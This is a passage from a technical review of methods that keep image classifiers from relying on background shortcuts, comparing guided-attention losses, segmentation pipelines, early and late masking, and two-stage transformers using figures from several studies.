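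Elisha and colleagues also kept their own loss and changed only the masks. ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 16.1 per cent without guidance to 24.1 with object masks and 26.1 with concept masks. On ObjectNet it rose from 35.1 to 41.7 and 42.3 respectively. Most of the benefit therefore came from using a mask of either kind. On the ordinary validation set, concept masks raised accuracy from 81.5 to 82.6 per cent, while object masks lowered it to 80.3, so naming the parts may avoid the loss of accuracy that guidance usually causes there.

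The evidence for that extra benefit is weak because scores vary between the paper's experiments, so only comparisons within a single experiment are reliable. On ImageNet-A, the concept-guided ViT-B scored 27.8 per cent in the main results but 24.1 in the test of individual loss terms, the same as object masks scored in the comparison of masks. On ObjectNet, the main results give 54.3 per cent and the mask comparison gives 42.3.

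Removing the background term cut accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1 to 19.1 per cent, and removing the concept term left it at 24.1. Chefer and colleagues reported the same figures, which is surprising because the two studies used different maps, masks and losses. At face value, both studies suggest that suppressing the background produces most of the improvement.

Errors in the concept list reduce accuracy. Skipping the filter lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 27.9 to 26.0 per cent, and a stricter filter that kept only 694 concepts lowered it to 24.6. GroundedSAM often misses parts that cover less than 2 per cent of an image. For medical images, Elisha and colleagues recommend concept lists written by experts.

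A more basic difficulty is that concepts can include context. Elisha and colleagues give the examples of a branch for a lorikeet and water for a duck. If the mask includes water, training rewards the network for using it, even when water is the shortcut that guidance is meant to remove.

### Tuning on human eye fixations

A vision transformer's attention can also be trained to match records of where people look. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, April 2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on 10,000 photographs from SALICON, a dataset that approximates eye fixations with mouse clicks. One part of the loss measured the difference between the network's attention map and a map of the fixations, and the other penalised changes to the final class token. Training updated only the attention layers, which hold about a third of the network's parameters.

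For the control, Knights repeated the training with shuffled fixation maps, pairing each photograph with the map from another. The shuffled maps still reflected general habits, such as looking near the centre of a picture, but had no connection with the objects in the photograph. The network trained on the correct maps matched human fixations better than both the control and the original network on all five measures.

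The control also shows how much of the change came from those general habits. Human fixations were denser on people and animals than on inanimate objects, by 0.077 on the study's scale. The difference was 0.021 for the original network, 0.025 for the control and 0.029 for the tuned network, so half of this small increase appeared even with the wrong maps. The preference for small objects over large ones depended more on the correct maps. The original network slightly favoured large objects, the control had no preference, and the tuned network favoured small ones, as people do.

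Accuracy did not change. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no difference" by 222 to 1 on ImageNet, 243 to 1 on corrupted ImageNet images and 89 to 1 on ObjectNet. Knights presents this as alignment without losing accuracy, but accuracy on ObjectNet did not improve either, whereas Chefer and colleagues had gained five points there.

The design helps to explain this. The classification layer was frozen, and the loss kept that layer's input, the class token, close to its original value, so predictions could change little. The attention map was a rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and uses no gradients. Such a map can move towards the places people look at without any change in what determines the prediction.

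The same approach failed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, whose accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3 to 68.7 per cent. Knights attributes this to the lack of separate attention layers. But the correlation between the network's Grad-CAM maps and human fixations, which the training was meant to raise, also fell, from 0.39 to 0.11. Extended GAIN and CAMAL both trained convolutional networks successfully using Grad-CAM, so the particular settings may have caused the failure.

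### Boxes and the energy loss

If a mask includes background, the network can keep using a shortcut there without a penalty, and if it leaves out part of the object, training penalises the network for using useful evidence. Annotators who draw a box around the object instead of tracing it accept some background in the mask because a box is faster to draw.

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, designed a loss to suit boxes. Their energy loss is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the box, with a minus sign:

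L = −Σ M A⁺ / Σ A⁺

M is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and A⁺ is the explanation map with negative values set to zero. If the values of A⁺ sum to 10 and those inside the box sum to 6, the loss is −0.6. Halving the map leaves the loss unchanged. The loss doesn't reward filling the box, so the map can concentrate on the object within it. The main alternative, the L1 loss, sums the absolute differences between map and box, so it also rewards covering the background in the box's corners.

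This difference matters when boxes are inaccurate. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by 10, 25 and 50 per cent, networks trained with the energy loss produced almost the same maps as before, while those trained with the L1 loss got steadily worse. On PASCAL VOC 2007, boxes for only 25 images, 1 per cent of the training set, raised the share of relevance inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points and lowered F1 by 0.3 points. Boxes for 10 per cent of the images did about as well as boxes for all of them.

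The best results came from B-cos networks, in which each class score is a weighted sum of the input values, so the explanation can be read directly from the weights. With guidance and pixel-level maps, 71.7 per cent of the relevance fell inside the boxes, and the F1 score was 79.4 per cent. The corresponding figures for an ordinary ResNet-50 were 55.8 and 69.0 per cent.

To test decisions as well as maps, Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, a set of composite pictures. In the training set, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water. In the test set, each kind appears equally often on land and water. They trained B-cos networks on two tasks, naming the bird and naming the background, using boxes for only 1 per cent of the training images. For the background task, they reversed the mask so that the area outside the box counted as the foreground. The worst group was waterbirds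 on land. Figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Guidance | Bird task, worst group | Bird task, overall | Background task, worst group | Background task, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| L1 loss | 51.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 82.2 |
| Energy loss | 56.1 | 71.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |

The reversed task is a useful check because the same training pictures and labels support both rules. Accuracy rose for whichever rule the mask favoured, so the boxes did influence what the networks used. But boxes for 1 per cent of the images only weakened the background shortcut. Even with the energy loss, the network misclassified 44 per cent of waterbirds on land.

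### Masks from a phrase

A description of the task can replace boxes altogether. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, give CLIP a phrase such as "a photo of a bird" and compute a Grad-CAM map of how well each image matches it. They combine the maps from several phrasings, scale the result to values between 0 and 1, and use it in a version of RRR:

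guidance loss = average of |input gradient × (1 − CLIP map)|

The user needs to know what the task is about, but not what the shortcut is. CLIP runs only once on each training image.

Errors in this mask are gradual. A pixel that CLIP rates at 0.7 receives 30 per cent of the full penalty, whether it is in the background or on the bird. The maps are also coarse, with 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of the image, so a small marker beside the object could share a cell with it.

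Petryk and colleagues report that accuracy on the worst-performing group of Waterbirds improved by 15 per cent when background and label matched perfectly in training. Accuracy improved by 2 per cent on distinguishing kinds of red meat, a task with noisier labels. The phrase has to name something CLIP can locate, so the method is better suited to birds than to subtle signs of disease.

Language can also guide training without any map. Gowda, Jain and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026). One trained the network so that similarities between its image features matched similarities between written descriptions of the classes. The other placed a frozen layer block from a language model between the image network and its classifier. On Waterbirds, accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 12.5 per cent to 18.2 per cent with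 the first method and 20.2 per cent with the second, so both networks still got about four in five of these pictures wrong. Class descriptions add information about birds, but nothing in the loss identifies which part of the picture is the bird.

### Pretrained segmenters and jointly learned masks

Segment Anything (SAM), a general-purpose model that outlines regions in images, seems an obvious source of free masks. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, found that it can do harm. They trained ResNet-18 networks on Grad-CAM maps with masks from three sources: SAM, the brightness of each pixel, and ALIGN, their own method, which trains a mask generator together with the classifier. Accuracy on held-out images from four photograph collections, in per cent, was:

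| Collection | No mask guidance | SAM | Brightness | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| LabelMe | 80.3 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| Caltech101 | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.86 | 99.98 |
| SUN09 | 81.8 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 |

Hong and colleagues write that external masks improved on no guidance, but SAM lowered accuracy on all four collections and did worse than brightness, which carries no information about objects. In their examples, SAM's masks were sometimes fragmented or nearly empty, and one outlined the surroundings of some dogs instead of the dogs.

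This appears to conflict with the success of automatic masks elsewhere. The difference is probably whether the segmenter selects the right object, rather than how neatly it draws the outline. TokenCut searches for the main object in a picture and GroundedSAM receives a text prompt, but SAM has no information about which object to select unless someone supplies it. When Elisha and colleagues prompted GroundedSAM with the class name, the results were nearly identical to those with true object masks.

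ALIGN needs neither masks nor prompts. Its generator, a small convolutional network, produces a mask M with values between 0 and 1. The classifier then scores the correct class twice, once on the image multiplied by M and once on the image multiplied by 1 − M. If d is the first probability minus the second, the generator minimises

(d − 1)² + 10 × size of the mask + roughness of the mask

The classifier first trains alone for 200 steps. Training then alternates between the generator and the classifier for another 100 steps, and the classifier's loss includes the disagreement between its Grad-CAM map and the current mask.

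This method has a weakness because the generator learns what to mark from the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises cows by grass. It gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 when it sees only the grass and 0.2 when it sees only the animal. A mask over the grass gives d = 0.7 and a first term of 0.09, while a mask over the cow gives d = −0.7 and a first term of 2.89. The generator therefore marks the grass, and the guidance loss then trains the classifier to keep using it. The penalty on mask size could favour a small cow over a large field, but no term in the loss specifies the intended object.

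Tests on new sources gave mixed results. Hong and colleagues trained on one photograph collection at a time and tested on the other three. ALIGN had the highest accuracy of five methods in 8 of these 12 transfers, but it averaged only 65.9 per cent, compared with 64.6 for ordinary training. They repeated the test on Terra Incognita, a set of wild animal photographs from automatic cameras at four fixed locations, where a new location means a new background. ALIGN came first in only 1 of these 12 transfers and averaged 31.8 per cent. Ordinary training averaged 31.1, and three other methods that use explanation maps without external masks averaged between 32.7 and 34.5.

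## Architectures meant to keep the background out

With guided training, the network still receives the whole image, so it can use the background if the training fails. Deleting the background before classification prevents this. Other architectures keep the whole image and rely on an attention mechanism or an extra task to direct the network towards the object.

### Segment, erase, classify

The segmentation-classification pipeline runs a segmentation network and then a classifier. For theirs, Bassi and colleagues used a U-Net for segmentation and the same classifiers they used for the ISNet. The first half of a U-Net shrinks the image in stages to extract its content. The second half enlarges the result to full size, using copies of the sharper early feature maps to place the edges precisely.

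They trained the U-Net first, froze its parameters and then trained the classifier on the erased images. The finished pipeline processes an X-ray in four steps:

1. The U-Net gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1 for belonging to the lungs.
2. The program sets scores above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0, which produces a mask.
3. It multiplies the image by the mask, which turns the background black.
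4. The classifier labels what is left.

If the mask leaves out a marker, the marker's appearance cannot reach the classifier, whatever the classifier has learned. No guidance loss guarantees this as firmly. The U-Net does process the marker, but it is trained on outlines rather than diagnoses, so a feature that predicts the class does not help it. In the tests with planted shapes, removing or reversing the shapes changed the pipeline's macro F1 by at most 0.001.

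The guarantee depends on the threshold in step 2. In preliminary tests, Bassi and colleagues trained the pipeline with the raw U-Net scores instead, and it still used the background. This is probably because a background pixel with a score of 0.05 keeps 5 per cent of its brightness, and a classifier can learn to amplify a faint marker.

The pipeline's main drawback is that both the U-Net and the classifier have to run for every image. With the same DenseNet121 classifier, an ISNet was 70 to 108 per cent faster than the pipeline and had almost 80 per cent fewer parameters. But the ISNet took longer to train, by about 82 per cent on the face images, even when the pipeline's total included training the U-Net.

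The segmenter is still needed after training. When Bassi and colleagues removed the U-Net from their COVID-19 pipeline and gave the classifier whole X-rays from other hospitals, its macro F1 fell from 0.645 to 0.217, close to the 0.215 it would have scored by labelling every image COVID-19.

Erasing the background can also lower accuracy on familiar data. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) reports an F1 score of 0.94 for identifying COVID-19 from whole X-rays and 0.83 from segmented lungs. Some of that drop is desirable, because whole X-rays contain shortcuts that work on familiar data, but we can't tell from these scores how much useful evidence was also lost.

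### Errors, thresholds and outlines

The pipeline's guarantee covers only what the segmenter erases, and segmenters make mistakes. Bassi and colleagues' U-Net reached an overlap with the reference masks (shared area divided by total area) of 0.924 on faces and 0.875 on chest X-rays, but only 0.61 on dogs. Low overlap means the mask keeps some background, cuts off part of the dog, or both.

A segmenter can also do worse on backgrounds that were not in its training data, which is where the pipeline needs it. In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) trained a segmenter on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and tested it on Waterbirds, which has the same birds pasted onto other backgrounds. They measured its accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true bird regions,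 divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. The score fell from 96.1 per cent on CUB to 91.8 per cent on Waterbirds.

Classifiers trained on the masked birds also lost accuracy on the new backgrounds, by 2.3 to 3.3 percentage points when the researchers trained the whole network and by 2.8 to 7.1 points when they trained only the final layer of a pretrained one. If the masks had erased the backgrounds perfectly, the two test sets would look almost identical, so most of this loss probably comes from errors in the masks.

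The choice of threshold can matter too. For tuberculosis, a threshold of 0.3 gave Bassi and colleagues' U-Net the best overlap on held-out images from the training sources. At that threshold, the pipeline's macro F1 on X-rays from a new source was 0.576, hardly better than an ordinary network's 0.566. A threshold of 0.5, which keeps less of the image, would have raised it to 0.631. A developer without X-rays from the new source could not have known this, and would have been misled by the overlap with hand-drawn lung masks, which fell from 0.904 to 0.896. The macro F1 scores have margins of about 0.05 either way, so some of the difference may be chance. The pipelines for the other tasks did not gain from a different threshold.

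Even a perfect mask leaves the outline of the object visible. In the LRP maps of the X-ray pipelines, Bassi and colleagues found relevance along the borders of the lungs. In the tuberculosis pipeline, they also found it in the erased area, which was plain black. The masks looked accurate, so the relevance did not come from leftover background. They suspect that the classifier learned to use the shape, size and position of the lungs, which could identify the source of an X-ray if, for example, hospitals position patients differently.

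The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Random shifts and rotations during training did not prevent the problem. A softer threshold that blurred the lung borders also did not improve performance on outside X-rays, although blurring hides only the fine detail of an outline, not its overall shape.

Methods that erase the background also differ in the colour they replace it with. *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) describes a method for recognising actions in videos that keeps only the person and fills the rest with a colour drawn at random for each video, because a single fixed colour might not be useful for learning features. A random fill prevents the classifier from relying on one particular colour, but it does not hide the person's outline.

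### Masking early or late

A program can apply the mask to the image itself or to the feature maps inside the classifier. Aniraj and colleagues call these early and late masking. If h is the part of the network that extracts features, g the part that turns them into class scores, x the image and m the mask, then

early masking: scores = g(h(x ⊙ m))

late masking: scores = g(h(x) ⊙ m′)

where ⊙ multiplies position by position and m′ is the mask shrunk to the size of the feature maps. Late masking is attractive because the early layers can use the whole image, and a design that also segments can share those layers between its two tasks.

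Masking a late layer can fail for the same reason that spurious mapping can occur, because a late unit at a foreground position may contain background information. In the three-pixel network from the discussion of Grad-CAM, the input (1, 0, 0) produces the late layer (0, 1, 0). A late mask of (0, 1, 0) leaves that layer unchanged, so the score is still 1, all of it from the background. An early mask turns the input into (0, 0, 0), and the score falls to 0.

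Aniraj and colleagues compared the two on the bird photographs, using ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and a vision transformer. They trained either the final layer alone, with the rest of the pretrained network frozen, or the whole network. Figures are accuracy in per cent at naming the species:

| Network | Masking | Original backgrounds, whole network trained | New backgrounds, final layer trained | New backgrounds, whole network trained |
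|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 89.6 | 66.0 | 76.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Late | 88.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Early | 90.3 | 80.1 | 87.0 |
| ViT-B | None | 89.4 | 76.7 | 68.4 |
| ViT-B | Late | 90.7 | 76.6 | 74.8 |
| ViT-B | Early | 91.4 | 86.9 | 88.8 |

Early masking did best on new backgrounds every time. When the whole network was trained, it also did best on the original backgrounds, so removing the background did not reduce accuracy on familiar data.

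With a frozen ConvNeXt, late masking gave most of the benefit of early masking. Aniraj and colleagues infer that features in that network stay close to the part of the image they came from. When they trained the whole network, late masking added only about two points, while early masking added almost eleven. One explanation is that training could now change the layers before the mask, and moving useful background information to a position the mask keeps can lower the classification loss. The two training schedules also differed in length and other settings, so the comparison does not isolate this cause.

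In a transformer, every patch can exchange information with every other from the first block, which would explain why late masking did not help the frozen ViT-B. Results for the fully trained ViT-B depended heavily on which tokens the final layer used. Late masking scored 74.8 per cent with the class token and the averaged patch tokens, and 84.5 per cent with the patch tokens alone. Early masking with the patch tokens alone scored 89.2 per cent.

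Moving the mask one stage earlier in a small ConvNeXt raised accuracy on new backgrounds from 77.2 to 81.2 per cent, and moving it to the image raised it to 88.0. In the largest ConvNeXt, accuracy was 79.4 per cent with the mask in its original position, 79.7 with it one stage earlier and 88.2 with it on the image. Aniraj and colleagues suggest that units in earlier layers respond to smaller regions, so less background information can enter the foreground.

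Late masking therefore guarantees only that the final layers receive nothing from background positions. Information from the background can still reach them through other positions. Both kinds of masking need a mask for every image at run time. Removing the mask reduced performance less for the classifiers trained on masked birds than for the COVID-19 classifier. With a frozen ViT-B, accuracy on new backgrounds fell from 86.9 to 82.2 per cent when the researchers stopped masking the test images.

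### A two-stage transformer with hard masks

The segmenter in that study learned from hand-made outlines of birds. The same group later proposed a design that needs only class labels. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, use one transformer to select patches and another to classify them. They call the model iFAM, for "inherently faithful attention maps". It works in five steps:

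1. The first transformer processes the whole image and divides its patches among K foreground parts and the background. For birds, a part might correspond to the head or a wing. Each patch receives a set of weights that add up to 1 over the parts and the background.
2. The program assigns each patch entirely to one part or to the background.
3. It merges the foreground parts into a single binary mask.
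4. The second transformer processes the image, but the mask blocks all attention to and from background patches.
5. The second transformer's output gives the class.

iFAM blocks the background inside each attention layer. A transformer computes a score for each pair of patches, then uses a softmax to convert the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A dog patch with a score of 1 and a grass patch with a score of 2, for example, get weights of 0.27 and 0.73. iFAM adds minus infinity to the score of every pair that includes a background patch, so the grass gets a weight of exactly 0 and the dog a weight of 1.

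The two transformers learn together. A hard choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses the binary mask to compute the prediction and the original soft weights to compute the gradient. The second transformer's classification errors can then change what the first one selects. Other loss terms encourage the parts to form coherent regions that have the same meaning in every image.

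On the standard two-class version of Waterbirds, iFAM reached 97.0 per cent accuracy on the hardest group. With ground-truth masks, early masking reached 97.2 per cent and late masking only 84.0, so inaccurate masks do not explain late masking's lower accuracy. On the 200-species version with new backgrounds, iFAM reached 86.1 per cent, and early masking with a segmenter trained on outlines reached 88.8.

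The researchers then removed one component at a time. MetaShift in this table is a test of telling cats from dogs, where most training dogs are outdoors and most training cats indoors, but all test images are indoors. Figures are accuracy in per cent, with four parts unless stated otherwise:

| Version | 200 bird species, new backgrounds | MetaShift, hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.1 | 88.6 |
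| Soft masks | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Second transformer frozen | 83.7 | 85.0 |
| No classification loss for the first transformer | 85.0 | 82.3 |
| One part, no part-shaping losses | 80.2 | 79.1 |
| No second transformer | 76.0 | 75.5 |

The second transformer in iFAM contributed most, because without it the model is a form of late masking. Hard masks mattered less. Soft masks had ruined Bassi and colleagues' pipeline, but iFAM's soft weights are already close to 0 or 1, so little background leaks through.

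iFAM guarantees that the content of unselected patches cannot influence the second transformer. It does not guarantee that the selection is right, or that the selection itself carries no information about the background. Suppose the first transformer selected only the head of a bird on water but the whole body of a bird on land. The second could then infer the background from the size of the selection without receiving a single patch of water. Aniraj and colleagues note that selectors trained only on a classification loss can encode the class in this way. Their part-shaping losses make it harder but do not rule it out.

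The model sometimes selected the wrong parts. When Aniraj and colleagues used eight parts on MetaShift instead of four, one part consistently covered indoor furnishings, and accuracy on the hardest group was 78.8 per cent. Dropping that part at test time raised accuracy to 81.7 per cent, and also dropping patches unusually far from the typical features of their part raised it to 83.0. A person can find such a part by looking at a few images. They also suggest automating the search by removing each part in turn and checking accuracy on held-out data, but that data would need to include images in which the shortcut fails, because otherwise removing the furnishings could lower accuracy.

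Medical images were harder. In chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, the tube that doctors insert as treatment can reveal the diagnosis. iFAM's AUC on the hardest group was 0.659, compared with 0.481 for the version without a second transformer. Dropping atypical patches and a part in the centre of the chest raised the hardest group's AUC to 0.690 but lowered the average AUC from 0.921 to 0.911.

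At run time, iFAM needs both transformers but no separate segmenter. Aniraj and colleagues estimate that it uses 22.8 billion operations per image, compared with 17.5 billion for an ordinary ViT-B. Their estimate assumes that the object covers 30 per cent of the image and that the program skips the deleted patches. The version they timed did not skip them.

### Foveated perception for robots

In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (July 2026) trained a small network to mark the image regions that matter for an instruction, such as a mug and the robot's gripper. "Foveated" refers to the fovea, the part of the eye with the sharpest vision. They use the network's masks, without deleting anything from the image, while fine-tuning robot models, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and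 instructions into movements.

The method is therefore a form of guided attention. If a is the model's average attention to each image patch and w is the mask value there, the guidance loss is

L = ‖a / Σa − w / Σw‖², averaged over the batch

Dividing by the sums means that the loss compares how the attention is distributed, not how much there is in total.

The guidance loss often conflicts with learning the movements. The gradients of the two losses pointed in opposing directions in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps. When this happens, the program removes the part of the guidance gradient that opposes the movement gradient. For example, if the movement gradient is (1, 0) and the guidance gradient is (−1, 1), the program changes the guidance gradient to (0, 1). Without this correction, the total loss eventually rose sharply.

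Sun and colleagues tested the model π0.5 on eight simulated tasks, first in familiar scenes and then with unrelated objects scattered on the table. With ordinary fine-tuning, the average success rate was 83 per cent in familiar scenes and 41 per cent with the added objects. Guidance raised these rates to 88 and 71 per cent. They also tested five tasks on a real robot arm, with 30 attempts per task in each setting. There, guidance raised average success from 60 to 69 per cent in familiar scenes and from 27 to 53 per cent in altered ones.

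Attention weights alone are weak evidence of what determines an output, but success rates, which measure behaviour, changed a great deal. The tests mostly added new distractions to a scene instead of reversing a known shortcut, so they measure resistance to clutter more directly than reliance on any particular background feature. The method does not guarantee that the robot model ignores the background, because the model still receives the whole image. It needs nothing extra at run time, because the mask network is used only in fine-tuning, but training that network requires people to label the relevant regions in recordings of robots.

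### Attention learned from labels alone

Attention gates are a less resource-intensive attempt to replace the pipeline. A gate multiplies each position in a feature map by a coefficient, which it computes from that map and a coarser one in a later layer. Training adjusts the gates to strengthen positions that help classification and weaken the others. The design that Bassi and colleagues tested, AG-Sononet, came from work on foetal ultrasound, where gates help a network ignore clutter.

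A shortcut predicts the label, unlike clutter. If every pug has a triangle in the background, strengthening the triangle's features reduces the classification loss, and nothing in the training data marks the triangle as background. On the dog photographs, AG-Sononet's macro F1 fell from 0.956 with the usual shapes to 0.019 with misleading ones, a larger drop than the ordinary network's. Its LRP maps for X-rays also showed the strongest focus on background markings of any network in the study. Attention gates add very little computation at run time, but they don't protect against a background that predicts the label.

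The self-attention in an ordinary vision transformer has the same limitation. When the shapes became misleading, the score of Bassi and colleagues' unguided ViT-B/16 on dogs fell from 0.637 to 0.399, a smaller drop than the convolutional network's. They attribute the smaller drop to attention that is spread more widely over the image. But it may partly reflect weak learning, because they trained the transformer from random parameters on only about 500 dog photographs, and its score of 0.637 with the shapes present means that it had not learned even the shortcut very well.

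In 2023 experiments by Aniraj and colleagues, fine-tuning the whole of a pretrained ViT-B on labelled, unmasked bird images made it more dependent on the background. Its accuracy on new backgrounds fell from 76.7 to 68.4 per cent, while its accuracy on the original backgrounds barely changed, from 89.2 to 89.4 per cent.

Attention trained on labels can help if the labels no longer agree with the shortcut. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, start from a convolutional network that has already learned a shortcut. Convolutional networks usually average each feature map into one number before the final layer, which mixes object and background. If a feature map has four cells with the values 4 for the object, 2 for the shortcut and 0 elsewhere, the average is 1.5, and the final layer can't separate the two contributions. Chew and Wang replace the average with an attention module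 that calculates a weight for each cell. If all the weight is on the object's cell, the result is 4 and the shortcut contributes nothing.

They retrained only the attention module and the final layer, on a small balanced dataset in which the shortcut did not predict the label. To measure the effect, they used pictures of objects joined to handwritten digits, where the digit was the shortcut. They swapped either half with that of another image and recorded how much the output changed. The object accounted for 69.9 per cent of the total change in the original network, 81.6 per cent after they retrained the final layer alone, and 95.2 per cent after they retrained the attention module as well. In a network trained without the shortcut, the object accounted for 95.6 per cent.

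The module weights a late layer, so large receptive fields could have undermined it. In the original network, however, most cells responded almost entirely to either the object or the digit. The earlier layers also stayed frozen, so retraining could not move information between cells. The method needs no masks and only a small extra module at run time, but assembling the balanced data requires knowing the shortcut. It gives no guarantee against shortcuts that remain in the balanced data.

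### Segmenting and classifying in one network

A multi-task network learns to outline the object and classify the image at the same time. Bassi and colleagues added a classification branch to a U-Net at the point where the image representation is smallest, and trained the network on the sum of a segmentation loss and a classification loss. Designers of such networks hope that the layers shared by both tasks will concentrate on the segmented region.

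The network learned to segment, and the planted shapes hardly affected its outlines. On chest X-rays, the overlap with the reference masks was 0.893 without the shapes and 0.886 when Bassi and colleagues trained and tested the network on images with them. But the classification branch relied heavily on the shapes, and its macro F1 fell from 0.667 to 0.156 when they were misleading. The face images showed the same pattern, with an overlap of 0.924 without the shapes and 0.926 with them.

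The two results are compatible because the shared layers can carry information about both the lungs and the shapes. The segmentation branch uses what it needs to draw the outline, and the classification branch uses whatever predicts the label. The segmentation loss penalises a bad outline but not the classification branch's use of the background. A multi-task network therefore does not guarantee that the diagnosis came from the lungs, and it could mislead a doctor who takes an accurate lung outline beside the diagnosis as evidence that it did.

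A network that segments and classifies images using shared layers needs no second network at run time, but the obvious ways to stop it from using the background give up that advantage. One is to run the network once to get the outline, erase the background, and run it again to classify the result. Bassi and colleagues expected this segmentation-classification pipeline with shared parameters to save little memory and no meaningful amount of time. Another is late masking, which uses the outline to mask the last shared layer. Preventing background information from crossing the mask would then require sharing only a few layers, or masking an earlier layer and running all the later shared layers twice.

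## Guided training and architectural approaches compared on the same tasks

Most studies of guidance and masking use their own images, networks and shortcuts, so it is hard to tell from their scores which approach works better. Bassi and colleagues (2022, final version 2024) trained both kinds of network on the same images and tested them the same way. They compared RRR, extended GAIN and their own ISNet with the segmentation-classification pipeline, a multi-task U-Net, attention gates and an ordinary vision transformer.

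### Three tasks with planted shapes

The smallest task had 501 photographs of three dog breeds, with 240 for training, 60 for validation and 201 for testing. The second had 13,932 chest X-rays of COVID-19, another pneumonia or healthy lungs for training and validation, and 3,180 X-rays from other hospitals for testing. The largest had 30,000 photographs of faces, in which the networks had to recognise rosy cheeks, high cheekbones and smiles. A face can have all three, so an image could contain up to three shapes. In the deceiving test for faces, a shape appeared only when its attribute was absent.

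The unguided network, RRR, extended GAIN, the ISNet and the pipeline's classifier used the same backbone, VGG-19 for dogs and DenseNet121 for X-rays and faces. The other three networks kept their own designs. All the networks started from random parameters. Random shifts, rotations and flips of the X-ray and face training images sometimes pushed a shape out of the frame. The dog photographs were left unchanged, so the shortcut was strongest there.

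The following results give macro F1 on the biased, standard and deceiving tests, in that order:

| Network | Dogs | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.926 / 0.419 / 0.071 | 0.775 / 0.434 / 0.195 | 0.974 / 0.641 / 0.398 |
| RRR | 0.851 / 0.548 / 0.299 | 0.464 / 0.458 / 0.426 | 0.794 / 0.770 / 0.557 |
| Extended GAIN | 0.935 / 0.445 / 0.100 | 0.410 / 0.306 / 0.219 | 0.886 / 0.773 / 0.633 |
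| ISNet | 0.548 / 0.553 / 0.548 | 0.775 / 0.775 / 0.775 | 0.807 / 0.807 / 0.807 |
| Pipeline | 0.519 / 0.519 / 0.518 | 0.618 / 0.619 / 0.618 | 0.794 / 0.794 / 0.794 |
| Multi-task U-Net | 0.522 / 0.455 / 0.380 | 0.667 / 0.341 / 0.156 | 0.985 / 0.665 / 0.351 |
| Attention gates | 0.956 / 0.214 / 0.019 | 0.943 / 0.386 / 0.047 | 0.985 / 0.616 / 0.326 |
| Vision transformer | 0.637 / 0.419 / 0.399 | 0.685 / 0.496 / 0.327 | 0.675 / 0.645 / 0.531 |

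The paper gives two figures for the unguided network on the standard dog test, 0.546 in its text and 0.419 in its table. Its count of 89 correct images out of 201 fits the figure in the table.

Only the ISNet and the pipeline kept their scores when the shapes disappeared or became misleading. The ISNet scored higher than the pipeline on all three tasks. Its lead was within the margin of error on dogs and faces but far outside it on X-rays.

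On the standard dog test, without the shapes, RRR scored 0.548, almost the same as the ISNet (0.553) and an unguided network trained without shapes (0.556). RRR had therefore learned as much about dogs as the other two, but it still relied on the shapes when they were present, and its score fell to 0.299 when they were misleading. On faces, RRR and extended GAIN both came close to normal accuracy without the shapes and lost much of it when the shapes were misleading. A network can therefore perform well without a shortcut and still rely on it when it is present, which only a test with the shortcut reversed can reveal.

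Neither RRR nor extended GAIN was consistently better. On dogs, RRR lost 65 per cent of its score from the biased test to the deceiving test, and extended GAIN lost 89 per cent. On faces, they lost 30 and 29 per cent respectively, and extended GAIN scored higher on the deceiving test.

The multi-task U-Net did unusually well on dogs, with its score falling only from 0.522 to 0.380. This may be due more to its loss weights than to its design. Bassi and colleagues gave the segmentation loss 99.9 per cent of the total weight for dogs, compared with 75 per cent for the other two tasks, so the classification loss had little influence on what the network learned.

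### A small gap can hide poor accuracy

On X-rays, RRR's macro F1 fell only from 0.464 to 0.426 when the shapes became misleading, the smallest drop of any network except the ISNet and the pipeline. RRR had mostly stopped using the shapes, but it had not learned to recognise the diseases well. Even 0.464 is low compared with 0.546 for the unguided network trained without shapes and 0.775 for the ISNet. Random guessing would get about 0.31 on these images.

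The gap between tests measures how much a network depends on the shortcut, while the score on the deceiving test also depends on how well the network has learned the intended task. Extended GAIN's gap on X-rays was also much smaller than the unguided network's (0.191 compared with 0.580), but it scored only 0.410 with the shapes in place, so its score had less room to fall. In the extreme case, a network that labelled every X-ray COVID-19 would have no gap and a macro F1 of 0.215.

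The X-ray scores also depend on natural shortcuts. All the test X-rays came from hospitals outside the training set, so a network that ignored the triangles could still fail by relying on hospital markings. This is probably why the ISNet beat the unguided network trained without shapes by 0.229 on X-rays but only matched it on dogs and faces, where Bassi and colleagues found no important natural shortcut in the background.

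### X-rays without planted shapes

Bassi and colleagues then trained the same kinds of network on X-rays without shapes. For COVID-19, the positive training images came from one hospital in Brescia, Italy, and the healthy and pneumonia images from Stanford. The test set had 1,515 COVID-19 images from the Valencia region of Spain, 1,295 pneumonia images from the US National Institutes of Health, and 370 healthy images from Maryland and Shenzhen, China.

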